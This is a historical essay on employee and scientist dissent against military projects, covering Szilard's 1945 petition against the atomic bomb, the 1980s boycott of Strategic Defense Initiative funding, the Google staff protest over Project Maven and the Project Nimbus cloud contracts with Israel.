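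Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Harry Truman. In his first petition, dated 3 July, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities", as Mitchell notes in *The First Nuclear Protest*. The petition would have ruled out any use of them in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, according to the archival note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. Szilard also sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded his colleagues that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' crimes.

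Scientists at Oak Ridge signed Szilard's petition, and one of them, the microbiologist Howard Gest, later wrote a memoir about it, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos, so the people assembling the weapon had no chance to sign it. Edward Teller, a physicist there whom Szilard had asked for help, later said that Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had told him not to pass it round.

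To win more support, Szilard softened the text. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and in that case to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The changes raised the number of Chicago signatures only from 59 to 70, including Szilard's. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed. The other signers ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner and the head of the biology division to research assistants, a technician and two members of an army engineering detachment.

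Officials later sorted the signers into two lists, "Important" and "Not Important", often noting the date a signer had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, concludes that the purpose was retaliation. That is a reasonable guess, but the lists do not show whether anyone lost a job for signing.

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the staff. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in his memo to Compton, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

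| How should the United States use the weapon? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the way most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| A public experimental demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
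| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

Both supporters and opponents of the bombing could cite this result in their favour. Some 87 percent accepted full use, at least as a last resort, but 85 percent wanted to try something else first or instead. The most popular option is ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an isolated base or a town. The sample was also imperfect, because section chiefs chose whom to ask and Daniels left out the staff of the Argonne site. Still, the final petition, which demanded that Japan be given a chance to surrender, was evidently close to mainstream opinion at the laboratory.

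### Why the objections did not reach Truman

The army compartmentalised the project, telling each worker only what he or she needed to know for the task. This limited what a spy could learn, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs was in fact passing secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. According to a press report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard told a Senate committee after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because scientists could not put "2 and 2" together.

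Compartmentalisation also kept objectors apart, so scientists in Chicago could not find out how many people at Los Alamos agreed with them. Even within the Chicago laboratory, Daniels delivered the poll questions by hand, marked them secret, and had every copy returned and destroyed. Objectors also had no lawful audience outside the government, because the public did not know the bomb existed. Employees whose company runs AI models on classified networks today can at least read that a contract exists, though they too cannot see how the customer uses the models.

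The only remaining route for the petition was the chain of command. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. All three officials worked for the project that was building the bomb the signers wanted to restrain. Groves disliked Szilard and thought such meddling endangered the project. He held the petition until August, and when it reached Stimson's office, an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

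The objections also came late. Scientists who waited until the bomb was certain to work before asking how the government would use it found that the government had already decided. The Interim Committee had reached its findings by the time Compton briefed the laboratory on 2 June, nine days before Franck's committee finished its report. The army tested the first bomb on 16 July, and Szilard dated his final petition the next day. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

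Truman probably would have made the same decision even if the petition had reached him. The idea of a demonstration did reach the Scientific Panel, which rejected it. To side with the petition, Truman would have had to favour the views of 70 scientists, few of them well known, over those of the senior physicists his own officials had chosen. Secrecy kept the objectors from getting a hearing and finding allies, but it probably did not change the outcome.

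The scientists had much more success after the project became public. Days after the bombings, the government published an official history of the project. Its closing chapter, reprinted by Nuclear Weapon Archive as *General Summary*, said that in a free country the people should debate the questions raised by the bomb. In October 1945 the administration backed a bill that would have given military officers a share in controlling atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Garisto's *December 1945* reports that scientists from the project were aghast. They lobbied against the bill, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that set up a civilian commission instead. Some also formed local groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which Physics Today describes as a response to the failure of the wartime appeals.

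### The pledge against missile defence money

In his 1983 speech Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His administration planned to spend $26 billion over five years on research for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Universities were to receive only about 5 to 10 percent of the money, but in March 1985 James Ionson, who ran the SDI office's university grants, told researchers that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and influence Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that his university would "not be so used".

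Ionson had told potential critics that their names had political value, and they responded by organising a pledge neither to solicit nor to accept SDI funds. Physics Today reported that David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, began the campaign at Cornell University in May. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two groups joined forces. In the pledge, which Thomsen (2018) reprints in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the signers argued that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible, and that a weaker one would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles and would endanger arms-control treaties. They also warned that the office might classify research that had begun in the open, and that anyone who took the money would add to the programme's legitimacy, whatever their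 private views.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. Kogut told reporters that the signers included 57 percent of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985, according to Physics Today. Engineers were less united. An electrical engineering director at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

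Wright and the other organisers wrote in the pledge that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress. They did not expect to leave the programme short of workers. *Interface with the Public*, an American Physical Society teaching text, observes that people who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. Publicising thousands of individual refusals produced a total that a senator could quote.

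Refusing SDI money was a much greater sacrifice for some scientists than for others. A theorist with no prospect of receiving any gave up nothing by signing the pledge. Ronald Probstein, an MIT engineer and missile expert, hesitated because other funding was scarce, but turned the money down, according to Science for the People, a magazine run by activist scientists. Some signers feared reprisals. In 1985 Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. That year the director of an army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with opponents of SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. In *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985), one professor said that turning down the money would probably hurt individual researchers.

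Employees of weapons laboratories and defence companies could not practically take the pledge. Unlike the academics, who had tenure and other sources of funds, they rarely controlled where their money came from, so refusing it might have meant resigning. About a dozen prominent scientists offered them a milder text, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked legislators to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,000 people from government and industrial laboratories eventually signed it.

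Signatures are a poor measure of a profession's opinion, because people who disagree have nothing to sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid for telephone interviews with 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They called the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 percent, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Most physicists evidently shared the organisers' view of the goal without concluding that nobody should do the research. A scientist could support such research and still decline to take part, but the poll gives little support to a boycott of the laboratory work.

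### David Parnas and the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had worked on weapons software for the US Navy and had never objected to military research. In 1985 the SDI office appointed him, at $1,000 a day, to a small panel on the computing needed to manage a battle in space. He resigned on 28 June with 17 pages of memoranda, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). The essays he sent with his letter appeared later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

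Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Within their normal operating range, bridges and analogue circuits respond to a small change in input with a small change in output, so engineers can calculate how these systems will behave and test a limited number of cases. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in input can send it down a different path, so nobody can check all the paths. Programmers make software dependable by running it in realistic conditions, finding faults and repairing them, often after customers have begun using it. He had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

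SDI's software could not go through that process. It had to detect an attack, track missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target. Programmers would have to write it without knowing what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change them at the time of the attack. An attack would also destroy unpredictable parts of the computer network. The only realistic test was a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could repair a fault. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not claim it was certain to fail. The United States therefore could not safely give up its own nuclear weapons and rely on SDI, he concluded.

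Other computer scientists disagreed. Charles Seitz, a fellow panel member, told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that he was not convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. Others pointed out that the panel's job was to explore such problems, and some expected testing methods to improve with the rest of the technology.

The strength of Parnas's argument depends on how reliable the shield had to be. He took literally Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. Simon Worden, an aide to the head of SDI, complained that physicists wrongly believed the aim was a perfect defence, when the office was "looking for a better way to deter war". Parnas's argument is much weaker against that aim, because an imperfect shield might still deter a Soviet planner who could not be sure which missiles would get through. But Reagan had made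 his promise to the public, and if officials were now defending a more modest goal, they had already conceded part of the argument to the critics.

Parnas (1987) said in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* that he had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised when he did not. He could take that risk because he was an outside consultant with a university post. Roy Woodruff, who managed research on X-ray lasers for SDI at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, fared worse. He resigned his management post in October 1985 because, he said, the physicist Edward Teller and an associate had given policy makers over-optimistic accounts of the results. He stayed at the laboratory and, by his own account, ended up as an entry-level analyst. Woodruff still supported the research and objected only to how his colleagues described it.

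### Those who took the money

The SDI office responded to the pledge by saying that it had plenty of other applicants. Ionson said the signers would have no impact because most of them worked in irrelevant fields. A spokesman added that the university branch had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. On those figures, if two-thirds of the applicants had withdrawn, the office would still have had about three proposals for every one it could fund. Gronlund herself conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

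Critics answered that the office would get second-rate research. Ionson replied, according to Science for the People, that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". It is hard to know whether quality fell, since only the office could compare the proposals it received with those it might have had. Parnas thought that refusing would matter if everyone who knew that the system could not be trusted also refused, but that was very hard to achieve with ten applicants for each grant.

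Many researchers who took SDI money did not think of themselves as building a missile shield. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used it for pioneering work on growing semiconductor crystals. Shealy could reasonably say that the crystals would be useful whether or not anyone launched a laser into orbit. Parnas heard a less flattering reason from colleagues who knew that Reagan's shield was unrealistic but told him that SDI was good for their laboratories. Neither reason addresses the organisers' complaint that every grant lent the programme a university's name.

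Some scientists supported SDI on its merits, and around 90 joined a committee in favour of it, including the physicist John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The committee's spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that protecting people from nuclear attack made good moral sense and that it was unscientific to oppose the idea so early. Participants at a 1985 seminar called defence "morally preferable" to a standoff that relied on the threat of retaliation. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign a critics' statement because he had not studied the programme and thought scientists should wait for the evidence. Waiting was not entirely neutral, however, because officials were already citing university participation to win votes.

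Another objection was that the boycott could limit colleagues' freedom. Jack Ruina had deep misgivings about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution in restraining university research or pressing colleagues to refuse it. A voluntary pledge interferes much less than a ban, though a junior researcher whose whole department has signed may not feel entirely free to accept SDI work. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. The Tufts University faculty voted for such a ban, but the administration declined to enforce it.

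### Effects on the programme, the budget and public debate

Neither protest stopped the work. Groves's bombs were ready on time, and the SDI office kept its researchers. The pledge had some effect on SDI's leaders, who wanted scientists' endorsement as well as their labour. In late 1985 General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, dismissed his scientific opponents as "only a few diehards". A year later he admitted that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side.

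The budget is better evidence that the opposition mattered. For the 1987 financial year the administration asked for $4.8 billion and Congress gave $3.5 billion. For 1988 the administration asked for $5.4 billion and could expect $3.9 billion or less, according to Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*. Both amounts were more than a quarter below the request, although spending was still likely to rise from 1987 to 1988.

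It is uncertain how much the pledge contributed. Scribner also mentions critical technical studies and anger in Congress over the administration's new reading of a 1972 treaty on missile defences. The American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take at least a decade of research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work. Parnas had told a congressional committee in December 1985 that "we cannot trust" the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut credited the scientists' campaign with convincing many members of Congress, but he was one of its organisers. A congressional aide who worked on the issue could not separate the boycott's effect from that of the other criticism and said only that "it all adds up".

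The critics could influence SDI's budget because Congress had to vote on it publicly every year. Each vote gave them a new chance to make their case, as votes on war credits had for the German deputies who opposed them. Congress had funded the atomic bomb largely without knowing what it was paying for, so Szilard had no appropriation to contest and no legislator to brief.

After 1986 it was hard to claim, as Reagan had implied, that most scientists thought the shield feasible. The pledge had less effect on the wider public. In a CBS News and New York Times poll, the share of Americans who believed that such a system could work fell only from 62 to 58 percent during 1985, a change that could have been chance. When Gronlund addressed almost 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott.

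## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018, Google employees persuaded executives to drop Project Maven, a contract the company had signed to help the Pentagon analyse drone video. It is the best-known case of employee dissent changing a military AI contract. The professors who turned down missile defence money in the 1980s could refuse their own grants, but Google's employees needed executives to act because the contract was the company's.

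### What Google agreed to build

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project, told The Verge in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* that analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 percent. The software would pick out vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. It would also let the military track individuals as they came and went, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first made Google's role public.

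Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, wanted Google more than any other supplier. He tried DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's research groups, without success, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed. In September 2017 it took on 18 months of work through an intermediary, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent.

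Google told reporters that it was providing open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified images. Its engineers also worked with the Air Force to adapt the product, including its user interface, according to an internal timeline described in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Had Google supplied only open-source software, which anyone can download, the military would have lost little by its departure. Quartz reported that Google also pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool for watching a whole city, in which a user could click on a building and see everything associated with it.

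In the leaked emails, Aileen Black, who worked on defence sales, expected Google to earn $15 million over 18 months and wrote that the programme's budget would grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". Certification mattered because the Pentagon was about to award a cloud computing contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

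### How staff found out

The people who negotiated the contract expected trouble. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that it would be "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but the company never did. Most staff outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after the signing, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). The engineer Liz Fong-Jones then drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to a press extract reproduced by the AI Now Institute. Details spread on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo published the story about a week later.

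Early that year a group of engineers in the cloud division had also refused their managers' request to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from all the others on a network. Agencies with secret data often insist on one. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers' objections and postponed the feature. Another said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope. Sympathetic colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine, and current and former employees credited them with setting off the wider protest.

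Bloomberg noted that the feature was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. Hölzle may not have wanted to overrule influential staff. In 2013, he had sided with several engineers who threatened to resign over reports that Google had helped with government surveillance.

### The letter, the resignations and the company's explanations

In the spring, employees circulated a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. By 1 June the total was above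 4,600, Firstpost reported. That was five or six percent of full-time staff.

The signers argued on moral grounds that Google could not hand responsibility for its technology to third parties, and on commercial grounds that the contract would damage the company's brand and its "ability to compete for talent" (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). The commercial argument gave executives who did not share the signers' ethics a reason to listen.

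By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, and many of them explained their reasons in a document circulated inside the company. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare. Others had lost confidence in executives, who they thought no longer listened. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google as a place to work. The protest also drew support from outside the company, including a letter from more than 700 academics.

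Management changed its account of the contract several times. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, first assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, 9to5Google reported. The company called the work "non-offensive", said people would review every image the software flagged, and suggested that it would save lives. Greene also told staff the contract was worth only $9 million. Executives promised a policy on the ethical use of machine learning within weeks, but employees were still waiting for it in mid-May.

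The assurance about offensive use was at best half true. The software labelled objects and a person decided whether to fire, so in a narrow sense it was an intelligence tool. But Manson found that the military had intended it for choosing targets. One of her sources answered "yeah, of course" when she asked whether Maven was meant to support strikes.

On 31 May The Intercept published the emails about the contract's expected growth. The next day Greene told her division that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal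 dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). A week later she admitted in an email that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She had not corrected it earlier, she wrote, because the correction would have leaked and caused more bad press.

The employees had asked for immediate cancellation and did not get it. Google went on working for the Pentagon for another nine months.

### The AI Principles and the cloud tender

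Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

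This was much narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology, and it may not even have excluded Maven, since the principal purpose of software that labels objects in video is arguably to label objects. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in early 2019 that another company would take over the Maven work and run part of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier, according to The Intercept (2019). So the reviewers accepted that Google could still rent computing power to the project that had led it to write the principles.

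In October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and because it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Amazon and Microsoft held higher security clearances, so Google was likely to lose anyway and gave up little by citing its ethics. Pichai had also quietly visited the Pentagon in late September to repair relations, according to Data Center Dynamics. But the two reasons were connected, because the air gap was among the measures Google needed to compete for the most sensitive parts of JEDI. The engineers who declined to build it may therefore have affected the tender more than the principles did.

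### Why the protest worked

Scarce talent is the most common explanation. Google was competing for machine-learning researchers in 2018, and Greene's superiors must have worried about recruitment. But few employees resigned, perhaps one in six thousand, and there is no evidence that Google could not staff the project. The threat was that many more might resign later and that graduates might decide not to apply.

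Google's internal forums probably mattered more. The company encouraged staff to debate product decisions and gave them mailing lists and message boards that reached every division. An engineer who learned about Maven could tell thousands of colleagues in an afternoon. Anyone at Google could read and sign the letter against Maven at their desk, whereas Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos.

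Press coverage made the dispute more damaging for management. Journalists repeatedly obtained documents that contradicted what executives had told their own staff. Greene cited the backlash when she explained the decision, which is the closest thing to direct evidence of its cause. She did not separate public criticism from staff criticism, but the two reinforced each other, because employees supplied the leaks and the resulting articles informed more employees.

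The contract's terms also made it easier for Google to satisfy much of the demand. Google could let the contract expire after 18 months without breaking an agreement or paying a penalty, and Greene could tell staff that it had always had an end date. Google gave up the chance at revenue that its sales staff hoped would far exceed $15 million, but executives find it easier to forgo revenue they only hope for than to cancel revenue they have already booked.

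Finally, the government hardly pushed back. American forces were fighting the Islamic State, and had reportedly used Maven against it since December 2017, but few people in the United States saw this distant war as an emergency. Nothing suggests that officials threatened Google with legal compulsion or exclusion from other contracts. They had little reason to, because other companies could do the work. Amazon was already handling some Maven workloads, and Google's departure put IBM, Amazon and Microsoft back in the running, according to PBS News Hour. Because the Pentagon could replace Google, the company's refusal did not stop the project.

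Google's leaders were also less committed than their rivals. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that a well-organised group had caught them "flat-footed" and set an agenda that management did not fully support. He added that Google's military veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters (Fortune, 2021). If he was right, a vocal minority prevailed partly because colleagues who disagreed did not organise.

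One case cannot show how much each of these conditions contributed. The publicity and the internal forums probably created the pressure, while the expiry date and the government's restraint meant that Google lost little by giving in.

### Letters that did not stop contracts

Employees at Microsoft and Amazon made similar requests in June 2018. Microsoft staff asked their company to end its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Amazon staff asked theirs to stop selling facial recognition software to police. Neither company agreed. Amazon did not suspend police use of the software until 2020, amid the national protests over the killing of George Floyd.

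In October 2018 Microsoft employees published a letter against bidding for JEDI. They quoted a Pentagon official who had said the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department", according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Microsoft bid anyway. In February 2019 employees objected to a $479 million contract to supply the army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

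Engineers were just as scarce at Microsoft and Amazon, and newspapers covered their employees' letters too, so neither scarce talent nor publicity can be enough on its own to explain the outcome at Google. Microsoft and Amazon already had large government businesses and the necessary clearances, whereas Google had avoided most military work and had once told its staff "Don't be evil". Google's employees could therefore accuse their executives of breaking a promise, while Nadella could tell Microsoft's employees that the company was doing what it had always done. According to Manson, many companies also let objectors work in a division without government contracts. This made them less likely to organise.

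Employees at a small company could find it harder to learn what they were objecting to. Clarifai, a New York start-up that made image-recognition software, had at first decided against military work, according to a press report reposted by R/GA Ventures, but it later joined Maven. Liz O'Sullivan, who explained the company's products to customers, recalled in NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used To Build Weapons* that the team sat in a windowless room with covered glass doors, and that she used to walk past and wonder what they were doing. Matt Zeiler, the founder and chief executive, says he briefed everyone he asked to work on the project before they wrote any code. Colleagues outside the team had no such briefing, and some raised ethical questions only after a news article revealed the Pentagon contract.

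In January 2019 O'Sullivan wrote to Zeiler asking him to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. According to her account for the ACLU, he answered at a company-wide meeting that he was willing to sell such technology to the government, and she resigned. Clarifai set up a subsidiary to pursue defence and intelligence contracts. Employees at a start-up have fewer colleagues to recruit to a protest than Google's employees had, and the company has little consumer reputation to protect. A government contract reportedly worth millions was also a major opportunity for Clarifai.

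### What became of Maven and of Google's promises

The military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon took on more of the algorithms and computing. Cukor also visited Palantir, a data-analysis company with a history of military work, and asked it to build the display that would show operators the results. Palantir was reluctant at first, but within about six months it produced a pilot that became the Maven Smart System.

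The system grew well beyond drone video. In 2022 American officers used it to find Russian positions and pass them to Ukraine, up to 267 in a day. NATO bought a version in 2025, and every US combatant command now uses it. An official told Manson that it had helped raise the number of targets the military could strike in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and to as many as five thousand with large language models. It supported the American attack on Iran in 2026.

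Google returned to military work gradually. The Intercept (2019) reported that employees had complained that year about start-ups backed by Google's venture fund analysing drone data for the army, which the employees saw as a way round the company's commitments. By late 2021 Google was seeking a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract. It also made another protest harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven. She told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that one lesson Google drew from Maven was to crack down on internal communication, and that layoffs had weakened employees further.

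Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, according to TechRadar. Executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. The employees who had won the pledge could not enforce it, because it was a company policy that management could rewrite without their consent. The pledge had lasted less than seven years. In 2026 Google agreed to classified military work for any lawful purpose.

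### Did the protest only move the work elsewhere?

Critics say that the protest only changed who built Maven. Later events largely support them as far as the Pentagon is concerned. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, but the project continued, and it gave Palantir a foothold that helped revive its military business. The objectors also gave up any influence Google's engineers might have had over the design. The engineers would probably not have used that influence for restraint, since the team's own timeline shows that it was considering how to meet the customer's wish for "more challenging use-cases".

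A harsher charge is that the protest led to deaths. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team, which had no part in the strike, blamed the delay that Google's resistance had caused. Software that spots people might have alerted the crew. But his claim holds only if Google's continued help would have produced a reliable system by then and put it on that drone, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. An equally uncertain argument can be made that targeting software contributes to civilian deaths. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school on a site that had once belonged to a naval base, killing more than 150 people. The historian Kevin Baker blamed an outdated database and a targeting system fast enough to make the error lethal.

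The signers had already answered the objection that others would do the work. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work "any less risky for Google". The objection is weak against their request that Google stay out, because a person can reasonably decline to build something that somebody else will build. It is much stronger against the hope of keeping AI out of war, because that would have required the other suppliers to refuse as well, which staff at Microsoft and Amazon could not bring about.

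The employees' factual warnings have held up better than Google's assurances. In 2018 the employees feared that the military would use Maven to select targets, while Google called it non-offensive. Manson, who had access to the officers who ran the project, concluded that the campaigners' concerns were "well-founded".

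## Two cloud suppliers to Israel: dismissals at Google, a partial withdrawal at Microsoft

In 2018 Google was able to meet much of its employees' demand by letting an 18-month contract expire. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a contract it could not easily leave, under which it and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Employees have protested against Nimbus since then, and Google has dismissed dozens of them and kept the contract. Microsoft lost the bid for Nimbus but sold cloud services to the Israeli military separately. It also dismissed protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its services.

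### What Google signed

Israel announced the Nimbus contracts in May 2021, the same month as an earlier round of fighting with Hamas. They run for seven years, and Israel can extend them to 23 years, according to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*. Officials had expected the companies to face pressure to boycott Israel. When reporters asked whether the suppliers could shut down their services, Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." The companies also had to build data centres in Israel and run them through local subsidiaries under Israeli law.

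Google knew before it bid that it would have little control over how Israel used its technology. In December 2020 a company lawyer told executives that winning the bid would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The next month, Google staff warned in a confidential report that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and could not restrict what the defence ministry or the security service moved onto its cloud. A consultancy that Google had hired recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google still bid, and estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly from banks and private companies, according to The Intercept's *Google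 Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

In October 2025 journalists obtained a final version of the contract. It bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaches their terms of service, according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The companies must also secretly alert Israel when a foreign court makes them hand over Israeli data. The Jerusalem Post reported that if they cannot legally name the court's country, they must pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours.

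At a Google staff meeting in October 2024, someone asked Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, how it made sure that Nimbus was consistent with its AI Principles. He answered that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy and terms of service. But an overview of the Nimbus contract on an Israeli government website describes a set of adjusted terms as "the only terms that shall apply", and Israel's finance ministry keeps those terms confidential.

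Google has also said that Nimbus is not directed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The internal documents partly support this, since they describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work and mention a separate contract for classified work. But the defence ministry and the armed forces are Nimbus customers, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024), and unclassified computing can be useful to an army at war.

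### Letters, sit-ins and dismissals at Google

The first objections came as the companies were signing their contracts. In May 2021 Jewish employees of Google asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to review contracts with institutions that supported Israeli violations of Palestinian rights. More than 500 Amazon workers signed an internal letter in support of Palestinians. Oracle, which had lost the tender, complained in court that Amazon had reserved a right to change its offer. CTech's *Oracle appeals to court to cancel results of Nimbus cloud tender* gave a demand from Amazon's staff as an extreme example of what might lead Amazon to do so.

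In a July 2021 interview, Google's director for cloud business in Israel, Boaz Maoz, said that Google listened to its staff but that "the opinions of the employees don't affect the way we run our business" (Orbach, 2021, *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*). In October, Google and Amazon employees published a letter asking their companies to reject Nimbus. They argued that the project would allow more surveillance of Palestinians and help Israel expand its settlements, according to Israel Hayom's *Google, Amazon workers demand tech giants pull plug on Israel deal* (2021).

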